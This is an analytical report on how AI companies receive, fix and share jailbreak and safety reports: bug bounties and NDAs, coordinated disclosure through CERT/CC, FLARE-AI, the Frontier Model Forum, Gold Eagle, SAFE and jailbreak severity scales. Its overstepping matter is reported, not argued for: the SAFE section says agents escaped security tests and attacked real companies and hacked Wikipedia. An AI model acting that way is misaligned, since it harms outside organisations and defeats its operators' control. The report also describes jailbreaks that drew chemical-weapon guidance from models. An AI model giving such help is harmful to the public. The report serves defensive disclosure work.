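| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
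| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

The effect was probably modest partly because exploiting a flaw draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another likely reason is that K3.1 Pro may have kept whatever its base model had already learned about hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that the model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Filtering the data before training a model from scratch might achieve more, but it would be a very expensive response to one report.

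The cuts also affect honest users, such as small organisations that want to test their own systems. They aren't permanent, since anyone with the weights can train the model further on hacking material. Their main advantage over a classifier is that they come with every downloaded copy and nobody can simply switch them off.

Anthropic's classifiers may have accidentally had a similar effect on Kimi K3. A US official accused Moonshot of training that model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and the copied data would have contained few answers to them. If this hypothesis is right, the effect of one company's safeguard carried over to a rival's model without the rival choosing it. However, K3.1 Pro's much higher score suggests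 that any such limit was easy to overcome.

### How jailbreak fixes differ from software patches

Jailbreak fixes and software patches both tend to fail against variants when they are made to match the reported attack. The text filters in Peng and colleagues' experiment had this problem, as did Apple's patch, and variants made up 41% of the zero-days Google counted for 2022. Training against imitations of a jailbreak serves the same purpose as variant analysis does for software, and it may be easier, because a language model can write thousands of imitations.

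But a software team can sometimes fix a flaw completely. In 2013, WebKit's developers closed every route to the flaw they had found, and the fix held until somebody undid part of it. A classifier learns from examples where to separate harmful requests from acceptable ones, so it has no faulty line of code to correct. Hayum of CNAS argues that this boundary is never perfect, so attackers can always find some way across. More training can make successful variants rarer and harder to find. Limits on what the product can do are more like an ordinary patch because ordinary software enforces them, but programmers can get those wrong too, and trusted-site lists have failed repeatedly.

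A broader fix also inconveniences users more in AI than in other software. Apple could have checked for a minimum size as well as a maximum without inconveniencing anyone. When an AI company widens a classifier, the classifier usually blocks more legitimate requests, unless the company also makes it better at telling them from harmful ones, as Anthropic seems to have done in biology.

Sometimes no amount of training can separate attackers from defenders, because both may send exactly the same request. Anthropic puts exploit development in this category. Whether to help depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, and neither is visible in the text. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

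## What stops a fix from reaching other companies?

Other companies may never hear about a flaw, or may hear about it and not fix it. Rich Barton-Cooper, the researcher behind the 23-model jailbreak test, ran into both problems when trying to warn every company whose models were vulnerable.

### One jailbreak, several companies

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, discovered the jailbreak on 9 September 2025 while working on ways to monitor AI agents. Within days, it worked on three of four leading models. Reporting it was harder because some companies had no procedure for jailbreak reports, and others attached restrictions that made it difficult to coordinate with anyone else, so Barton-Cooper used informal channels as well as official ones.

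In October, Barton-Cooper emailed screenshots of several dangerous answers to the safety address of xAI, now called SpaceXAI. They included redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply, according to an August 2026 essay that Barton-Cooper wrote with Gleave of FAR.AI. xAI's stated policy, in its *Trust & Safety*, is to take every report seriously.

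Grok 4 resisted the jailbreak much better in a later retest, so someone may have acted despite the automated reply, though SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed why the model improved. Other companies' new models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had the flaw when they were released.

Well-connected researchers have trouble too. According to the essay, companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act.

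A lasting fix can be unlikely even when each step toward it will probably succeed. Suppose a report must reach the right team, the team must judge it serious, the company must pay for a fix, and the fix must carry over to the next model. If each step has an 80% chance of success (an invented number), the chance of a lasting fix at one company is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If five companies have the flaw and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five get a lasting fix is about 1%.

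A tester who already works with several companies can at least report a flaw to all of them. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the vendor Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the four companies disclosed it separately, with Google last, so other developers may have had to wait weeks for the details.

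### Which reports companies accept

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their bug bounties. The table shows the main rules as of August 2026. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that requires the researcher to keep information secret.

| Company | Route for jailbreak reports | Confidentiality | Can the researcher tell other affected companies? |
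|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty, by application | NDA covers all findings | Unclear |
| Anthropic, biology | Private bounty, by application; public form | Bounty participants sign an NDA that covers even fixed jailbreaks | Unclear without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Unpaid programme for Fable 5, open to anyone | No NDA; researcher agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic | Yes |
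| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | No NDA; bounty rules ask for reasonable notice before disclosure | No stated ban |
| Meta | Excluded from bounty | Bounty rules require reasonable time for a fix before disclosure | For bounty reports, only after that time |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated for emailed reports | Not stated |

OpenAI has several bounty programmes with different rules. In March 2026 it launched a public bounty for safety problems that covers prompt injection but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). In July it turned its biology bounty into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak.

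Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty program since it began rewarding reports about generative AI in 2023. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the version introduced in October 2025, which still excludes them but covers attacks that leak private data or change a victim's account. Meta accepts reports about its language models only if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. xAI directs researchers to report both jailbreaks and prompt injection to its safety address.

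These differences are older than Barton-Cooper's report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, a comparison from July 2025, already recorded the exclusions at Google and Meta. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal biology jailbreaks, and the company also takes jailbreak reports by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore somewhat overstate the problem when they argue that a researcher who can't or won't join a private bounty has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to weapons. But Anthropic doesn't promise in that document to pay for the reports or publish what it does with them.

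A report that meets a programme's subject rules can still fail its other requirements. OpenAI's public bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises this threshold as too high. An attack that worked on one try in 20 would fall well short, but would succeed about 500 times if sent to 10,000 users' agents. OpenAI makes exceptions for less reliable attacks with serious effects if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

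Accepted reports may also leave no public record. OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers to security flaws in its products but not to jailbreaks, so a competitor can't look up the jailbreaks in the CVE catalogue.

### Promises of silence

The companies that pay for jailbreaks impose the strictest secrecy. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and its terms are much looser. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) sums them up as "we buy bugs, not silence".

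If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and reports it through Anthropic's biology bounty, the NDA bars them from disclosing it outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether the researcher could still warn OpenAI. A cautious researcher might therefore tell only one company, or nobody.

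Anthropic's other policies, by contrast, support reporting flaws to other companies. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each one. In its public bounty rules from May 2026, Anthropic also promises never to try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. But those rules cover flaws in code and infrastructure and exclude jailbreaks.

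The cybersecurity programme for Fable 5 shows that Anthropic can accept jailbreak submissions on more open terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the government acted against Fable 5. The timing supports this, but another possible reason is that Anthropic considers biological information more dangerous to release.

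Politicians have raised the same concern about software flaws that companies find with Anthropic's Mythos model. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that contracts should not stop anyone from "warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026).

### Liability and rivalry

Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports. If a company acknowledges a jailbreak and somebody later uses it to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can cite the acknowledgement as evidence that the company knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks for this reason. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though the company later backed away from it.

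OpenAI's testimony shows that it worries about liability, but it doesn't show that this worry led any company to ignore a report. Understaffing would explain an automated reply just as well. OpenAI still pays people who find jailbreaks, even though it has been sued over a user's suicide. Ignoring a report can also be legally risky, because the researcher has a copy and can show when the company received it.

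Researchers also have legal worries. Testing whether a model will give harmful answers can break the developer's usage policy, and a company's promise not to sue may not cover work outside its bounty programme. Meta's *Terms & conditions*, for example, authorise security testing of products within the bounty's scope, but a researcher studying jailbreaks can't be sure of the same protection.

Competition gives companies a reason to play down flaws reported to them. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and they usually grade jailbreaks themselves by rules they don't publish. The withdrawal of Fable 5 after one reported jailbreak may have made them more cautious. A company that shares its jailbreaks with competitors also gives them evidence they could use against it.

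A fix can also drive away customers. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. If a rival copied that restriction, some of those professionals might move to a model without it. Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle now that Anthropic has published a classifier design that needs much less of it, but other companies still have to train their own version.

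### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

A company won't fix behaviour that it considers acceptable. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but is willing to let it find easier ones. Another developer might allow both, so a report from Anthropic about the harder ones wouldn't describe a flaw in that developer's model.

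Under Anthropic's draft scale, the severity of a cybersecurity jailbreak also depends on what attackers can already do. One example is a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would rate as severe then if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

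This makes sense as a measure of how much the jailbreak helps an attacker. But if several companies leave the same ability unprotected, the weakness can look less urgent to each of them, because each can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds little when attackers could use another company's. Google (2023) used similar reasoning in its original reward rules, which excluded harmful answers that people could already find online.

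The scale also accounts for how easily attackers could obtain the jailbreak. A public technique gets the highest score on that measure, while one that a trusted researcher keeps secret can get zero. Reports from researchers who act responsibly may therefore get a lower rating, although Anthropic can raise the final score if it thinks the formula understates the danger.

### Resistance follows investment

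In December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute presented evidence in *State of Jailbreaks* that models don't come to resist jailbreaks simply by becoming more intelligent. Davies's team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, for another that came out six months later. Davies attributes the increase to companies' targeted work on classifiers and training. If that is right, companies can't rely on greater intelligence alone to make outside reports less important.

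Davies also compared models' resistance to attacks in a Gray Swan competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Neither comparison measures investment directly. Hours of work are also a rough measure, since they depend on the attackers' skill and which attacks they already know. The best evidence is that the team took far longer to jailbreak the same model for biology requests than for other harmful ones. The model's general intelligence can't explain that gap, but the company had put more work into its safeguards for biology requests.

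Resistance also varied between companies. Some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours. A company whose models are easier to jailbreak therefore can't expect its next one to match a rival's protection just by being more capable. Investment doesn't guarantee safety either, because Davies's team had jailbroken every model it tried.

### Models that nobody can repair

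A developer can't recall an open-weight model. Meta put filters around its newer Muse Spark 1.1, but it can't add them to copies of Llama 4 Maverick that people have already downloaded. Those copies will keep the flaw unless the people running them add a filter or retrain the model, and Meta may not know who those people are.

Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can also remove its safeguards. Davies reported much less progress in protecting models when attackers can change the weights, and a summary of the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Better reporting could help honest deployers protect their customers, but attackers can still choose not to install a fix.

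Developers have more control over models that run on their own servers. They can put a new text classifier in front of an old model, or retire the model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Until the developer retires it, a deployer may prefer to keep the old model because a new one could change how its product works. Customers of that product can then still be using a vulnerable model even if the developer's latest one is safe.

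Bounties do little to help with this. OpenAI stopped accepting biology jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 after 27 July 2026 and now rewards only those for GPT-5.6 and later models. Anthropic gives its bounty testers access to the safeguards on its latest, most advanced model. This directs researchers towards the most capable models and gives them less reason to check whether a fix reached older ones.

### Does secrecy protect users?

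Publishing a working jailbreak before companies have fixed it can help attackers, as the public sample of the 2021 attack on Microsoft Office seems to have done. The danger may last longer with AI, because a jailbreak that one company has fixed can still work on its rivals' models and on downloaded models that will never receive a fix. That is a good reason to keep the exact prompt secret even after the first company has fixed its model.

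That isn't a good reason to keep the prompt from other affected companies, which need it to protect their users. Software researchers traditionally agreed to a time-limited embargo, often a few months, and could privately warn affected companies during that time. The NDAs for AI bounties have no such time limit, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

Secrecy also offers less protection if other people are likely to find the same jailbreak. After Barton-Cooper's discovery, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny independently published a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 that used similar techniques. One case can't show how often jailbreaks are rediscovered, but it does show that a company can't rely on a researcher's silence. Strict NDAs may even lead to more publication, because researchers who refuse to sign them sometimes post their jailbreaks on social media.

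Barton-Cooper published the test results and the general types of technique, but not the prompt. The public could see which models were vulnerable, and affected companies could ask for the details.

### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google argues that bounties are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several fields. It says users should report jailbreaks through its products instead. Brown and Jaycox add that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, that duplicates are hard to identify, and that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks.

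The first of these reasons is weak for dangerous requests, because someone who gets help with a weapon can harm people who never used the model. Duplicates are a real problem, but Anthropic deals with them by deciding for itself which universal jailbreaks are new enough to reward. This lets the programme work, though researchers have to trust the company's judgement.

A company can learn a lot from individual jailbreak reports, as the *Rapid Response* experiment showed, even though Google is probably right that nobody can fix every jailbreak. According to Axios, Anthropic has also said that no company can yet make a model perfectly resistant, and it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find. OpenAI once made much the same argument as Google, that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs", but it now pays $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak.

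Reports sent from inside a product can include the model version and the context, which help engineers reproduce a problem that might appear only once in a hundred tries. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, though, they could flag a single answer but found no way to explain a jailbreak technique. The thumbs-down button gave no confirmation that anyone had received the report, and Google warned on its legal complaints form that submitting it didn't guarantee any action.

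Such tools can help Google find common problems among millions of conversations, but they are poorly suited to a researcher with one jailbreak that works on many harmful requests. In 2024 Google said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, including how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates. Its dedicated AI bounty, introduced in 2025, still excluded jailbreaks.

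## What could spread fixes across the industry?

Barton-Cooper had to find a contact at each company and report the same jailbreak to each one. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' software can hand that work to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done it since 1988. Several plans for spreading AI fixes build on this service.

### How CERT/CC handles a shared flaw

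Suppose a researcher discovers that home routers from five makers accept fake software updates, and reports the flaw through VINCE, the center's online platform. Analysts check the flaw and work out who else might have it, including makers the researcher never tested. This can take a long time. After attackers began exploiting a flaw in the logging tool Log4j in 2021, the US government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected programs, according to CyberScoop.

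The center then privately tells every maker it has identified about the flaw, and nobody publishes it while the makers write and test their patches. This embargo normally lasts 45 days from the first report, whether or not every maker has finished, so one slow company can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The flaw gets a CVE identifier, or several if the makers' code is separate. When the embargo ends, the center publishes a note that describes the flaw and lists each maker as affected, not affected or unknown. Customers can look up their router's maker, and a maker that the analysts missed may recognise its own product in the description.

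CERT/CC can't force a company to patch anything or even reply. Most companies' entries for the two jailbreaks it published in April 2025 still read "unknown".

AI developers usually can't install the same patch, as router makers that share code can, so a coordinator has to give them something else. The most useful thing to share is probably a working example of the attack, since Peng and colleagues showed that a company can build a good defence from a single one. However, a working example is also what an attacker would most like to steal.

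### Five schemes for AI

Since March 2025, companies, researchers and the US government have started or proposed at least five schemes that could help spread safety fixes across the AI industry.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What they share | State | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI companies | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Running since March 2025 | General statements, no figures |
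| FLARE-AI | Anyone can report; a few organisations receive reports | AI flaws and incidents of any kind | Demonstration, July 2026 | No figures |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies and willing companies | Software flaws and patches | Launched July 2026 | Little public information a month later |
| SAFE | Open to developers, deployers, researchers and others | Security incidents involving AI agents | Draft, August 2026 | Not yet running |
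| Independent clearinghouse | Researchers, developers and governments | Jailbreaks | Proposal, August 2026 | Not yet running |

### One report for every company

FLARE-AI is a website for reporting flaws in AI systems. Its developers first examined 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security organisations and groups that collect reports of AI flaws. Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), found that researchers often don't know where to send a report, and that recipients rarely pass it on. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

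The site asks a few questions to classify the problem and then shows only the relevant fields. Six are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a standard report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests which developers, government agencies and incident databases should receive it, though the reporter makes the final choice. The site doesn't accept child sexual abuse material, which is illegal even to possess, and refers people who find it to the authorities.

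CERT/CC is one possible recipient of these reports. Experts there review reports in VINCE and can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The link to CERT/CC may matter more than the form, because reporters can only choose companies they have thought of. Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the university and advised the project, said a typical reporter is "not looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness.

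In July 2026, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but that doesn't commit them to acting on the reports it sends.

Better delivery of reports would help only modestly. In the earlier example, a lasting fix required four steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The first step was getting the report to the right team. If FLARE-AI made that step certain, the chance of a lasting fix at one company would rise from 41% to 51%, and the chance of one at all five companies would rise from about 1% to 3.5%.

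### What six companies share in private

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other flaws, about people trying to break into their models, and about abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member may use what it receives only for safety and security. For example, it can build a test from a jailbreak that a rival shared, or generate training data to fix the same flaw in its own model.

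The Frontier Model Forum's information sharing is the only one of the five schemes known to have passed jailbreaks between competitors. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. In May, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document reports how many jailbreaks members shared, how many members had the same flaw, or how long they took to fix it.

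Outside tests give some reason to doubt that the agreement spreads fixes. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the summer of 2026, although Google had been a member of the Forum since the agreement began. Google may never have received those techniques through the Forum, or may have received them and decided that a fix would block too many legitimate users. Only the Forum and its members know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for information on how much the members use the channel. Totals would answer much of this question without revealing any attack.

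The Forum is also limited by its membership, which doesn't include SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba or Moonshot. These companies made some of the models that did worst in the tests of verse and universal jailbreaks. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. That could help the industry's weakest models more than closer cooperation among current members would, but members would have to give working attacks to companies they have less reason to trust.

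### The US government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the US Treasury and other agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, a central office that collects reports and passes them to the people who need them. The agencies were to do this in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. The government launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle.

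Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in software, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks. A prompt-injection flaw that already has a CVE identifier, such as EchoLeak, might qualify, but a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon probably wouldn't. Anthropic has promised to take part. It has separately promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. Officials could then warn other developers, but the order doesn't require them to.

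Security experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) disagreed about whether the clearinghouse was needed. Stamos thought private companies were already doing the work well. Moussouris saw "real value" in an office that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, provided the government runs it well. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, thought most people would still report a flaw to the software's maker first. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have all started their own coordination projects, so a researcher may soon have to choose between coordinators as well as companies.

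The plan also depends on CERT/CC, whose VINCE platform Gold Eagle uses to receive and disclose flaws. Moussouris warned that the center can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The university's engineering institute, which runs the center, plans to use AI to sort the reports. Analysts could have to divide their time between jailbreaks reported through FLARE-AI and thousands of ordinary software bugs.

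### Learning from accidents

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report when an AI agent broke into another organisation's system, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no permission, as well as some near misses. The draft followed several cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from security tests and attacked real companies. One of the victims, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, helped write the proposal.

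A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would also have to keep the agent's prompts, permissions and record of actions. An Nvidia executive compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder.

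The proposed SAFE working group would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend defences. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that the group could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. These would suit the product flaws that keep returning in AI agents, since a deployer can copy a setting without retraining a model. It would also help that SAFE's members would all face the same deadlines. After Irregular reported breaches to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the companies disclosed them up to seven weeks apart.

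But OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive noted when the draft appeared. In the spring, one of OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Wikipedia in Germany, and the company didn't report it at the time. In September, OpenAI promised its own reporting framework (MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026)).

SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which gives pilots who report an unintentional violation some protection against penalties. SAFE cannot offer legal protection to a company whose report might later be used in a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that companies wanted to share anyway. That may be true, but companies would find it harder to hand over the records of a serious accident than to support a draft.

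### Reports required by law

California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a first report on any serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

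Neither system automatically sends a company's report to its competitors. California plans to publish an annual summary from 2027 that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Lawmakers may learn from it which kinds of accident are common, but it will come too late and with too little detail to help an engineer reproduce a flaw.

Most jailbreaks would also fall below the reporting threshold. Both systems focus on serious events such as deaths, stolen model weights and loss of control over a model. If a researcher finds a dangerous jailbreak before anyone has used it, the developer would usually have nothing to report, although that is the best time to warn other companies.

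The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping compulsory reporting separate from voluntary sharing, because companies would share less if telling a rival about a jailbreak also triggered a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum's members have an interest in lighter reporting duties, but the concern is reasonable. A regulator could still pass the technical part of a report to other developers without naming the company that filed it.

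### An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose the closest equivalent to CERT/CC. An organisation outside the companies would accept jailbreaks year-round from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak by a published standard, and outside specialists would judge whether the harmful answers were accurate. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and pay them a reward from a fund the developers contribute to. It would also release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model took to fix.

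The scheme's statistics could provide much of the missing evidence on whether fixes carry over between companies. A single report would show which systems were vulnerable on a given day, and the statistics would show how long each company took to fix the flaw after hearing of it. The public would also see which companies were slow, so those companies might not want to pay for the scheme. Google prefers not to reward jailbreaks at all, so it would have to change its position to take part.

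Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies would gain enough to join anyway, since they would hear about flaws sooner and could share data for training classifiers. Their argument is more plausible for a company that already invests heavily in safeguards than for one that sends automated replies to reports. Governments could require companies to join, but the proposal begins with voluntary measures, including narrower NDAs that would let a researcher warn every affected developer.

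### Leaks and competition law

Each additional person who knows about an unfixed jailbreak might leak it. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% with six recipients and 39% with 50. A coordinator should therefore probably tell developers first, since a developer that hosts its own model can protect all its deployers at once. Deployers that run downloaded models would have to wait longer, even though they need the warning most.

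A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract thieves. Moussouris made this point about Gold Eagle, asking why hackers would attack a thousand projects separately if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". A jailbreak clearinghouse could reduce this risk by deleting harmful answers once an expert has checked them, and by storing prompts separately from the names of the models they work on. Some risk would remain, because companies need to see the jailbreak to build a defence.

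The end of the embargo is also harder to handle with AI models than with routers, because downloaded models may never get a fix. A coordinator would usually do better to publish only the general technique, as Barton-Cooper did.

Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange confidential information, particularly if doing so could lead the companies to restrict their products in the same way. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and defences. The Record reports that Gold Eagle relies on this law.

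The protection has been unreliable. The act expired in September 2025, returned in November and lapsed again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It was due to expire again at the end of September 2026, and that month *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advised companies to consider protecting themselves by contract as well. Congress also wrote the act for attacks on computer systems, so it might cover a jailbreak that helps someone write malware but is less certain to cover one that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

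The Frontier Model Forum designed its agreement to comply with competition law, which is one reason the agreement tightly limits what members can share and how they can use it. Members have exchanged jailbreaks under those rules, so the law evidently doesn't rule out sharing. An agreement among all developers to refuse the same customers, such as penetration testers, would carry more legal risk than a warning about an attack.

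### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

A coordinator that receives hundreds of jailbreaks has to choose which to deal with first. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes. CNAS proposed four slightly different axes for government use.

| Anthropic's axis | What raises the score | Closest CNAS axis |
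|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers expert help that existing tools can't | Unlocks |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Diffusion, in part |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Diffusion |
| No equivalent | It works in long conversations or on an agent's extended tasks | Depth |

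Adding up the four scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor can raise the resulting level, for example if nobody can fix the flaw soon, but cannot lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic would start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

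If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessor stops and rates it CJS-0, however broad or easy to find the jailbreak is. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the jailbreak's rating therefore falls to CJS-0 once every scanner can find the flaw.

Attackers can use rival models as well as scanners. Suppose one jailbreak gets five companies' models to write an advanced exploit that no other tool can produce. The first company could reason that attackers can already get the exploit from the other four, so its own model adds nothing and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the other four reasoned the same way, all five would rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even though together they have given attackers something new.

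If four of the five companies fix the exploit anyway, the fifth company's score jumps from zero to high, although its model hasn't changed. Attackers can keep using the exploit until the last company fixes it, so each company has little reason to go first. A scheme for spreading fixes needs to give companies that reason.

The draft counts other AI models among an attacker's existing tools, but it doesn't specify whether to include what they do only when jailbroken. Most of the problem would disappear if assessors counted only what rival models do without a jailbreak. A low score would still make sense when other companies deliberately allow the behaviour, as Anthropic argued about the flaws Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers. In that case, fixing one model achieves little, and the other companies don't intend to change theirs.

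Software security avoids this difficulty. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for software flaws. Its basic score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what damage results, so a flaw in one router doesn't score lower because four other routers have it.

CNAS's scale has a similar weakness, because its "unlocks" axis gives low ratings to abilities already available elsewhere. But Hayum wants government staff to test each jailbreak on models across the industry, so the assessor would at least know that several companies had the same flaw. A coordinator with that knowledge could give each shared jailbreak a second score for how much attackers would lose if every company fixed it. In the example with five companies, that score would be high from the start.

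### Tests and filters that anyone can use

Companies can also spread fixes by publishing the tools they use to find and block flaws, without telling each other about individual flaws. *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules* (Tarre, 2026) lists several such tools from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia's Garak scans a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on AI systems, and its RAMPART turns a past incident into a test that engineers can run repeatedly.

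RAMPART helps with recurring flaws because one company's incident can become another company's regression test. It would suit the image leaks in chat products, where a tester only has to check whether the product sends data to an outside address. But a shared test can't make anyone act on the result. Google could have run FAR.AI's persuasion test before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, yet the model did worse on it than its predecessor. Companies can also train on a public test until they pass it, so whoever maintains one should keep some cases private. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could serve as the pass mark.

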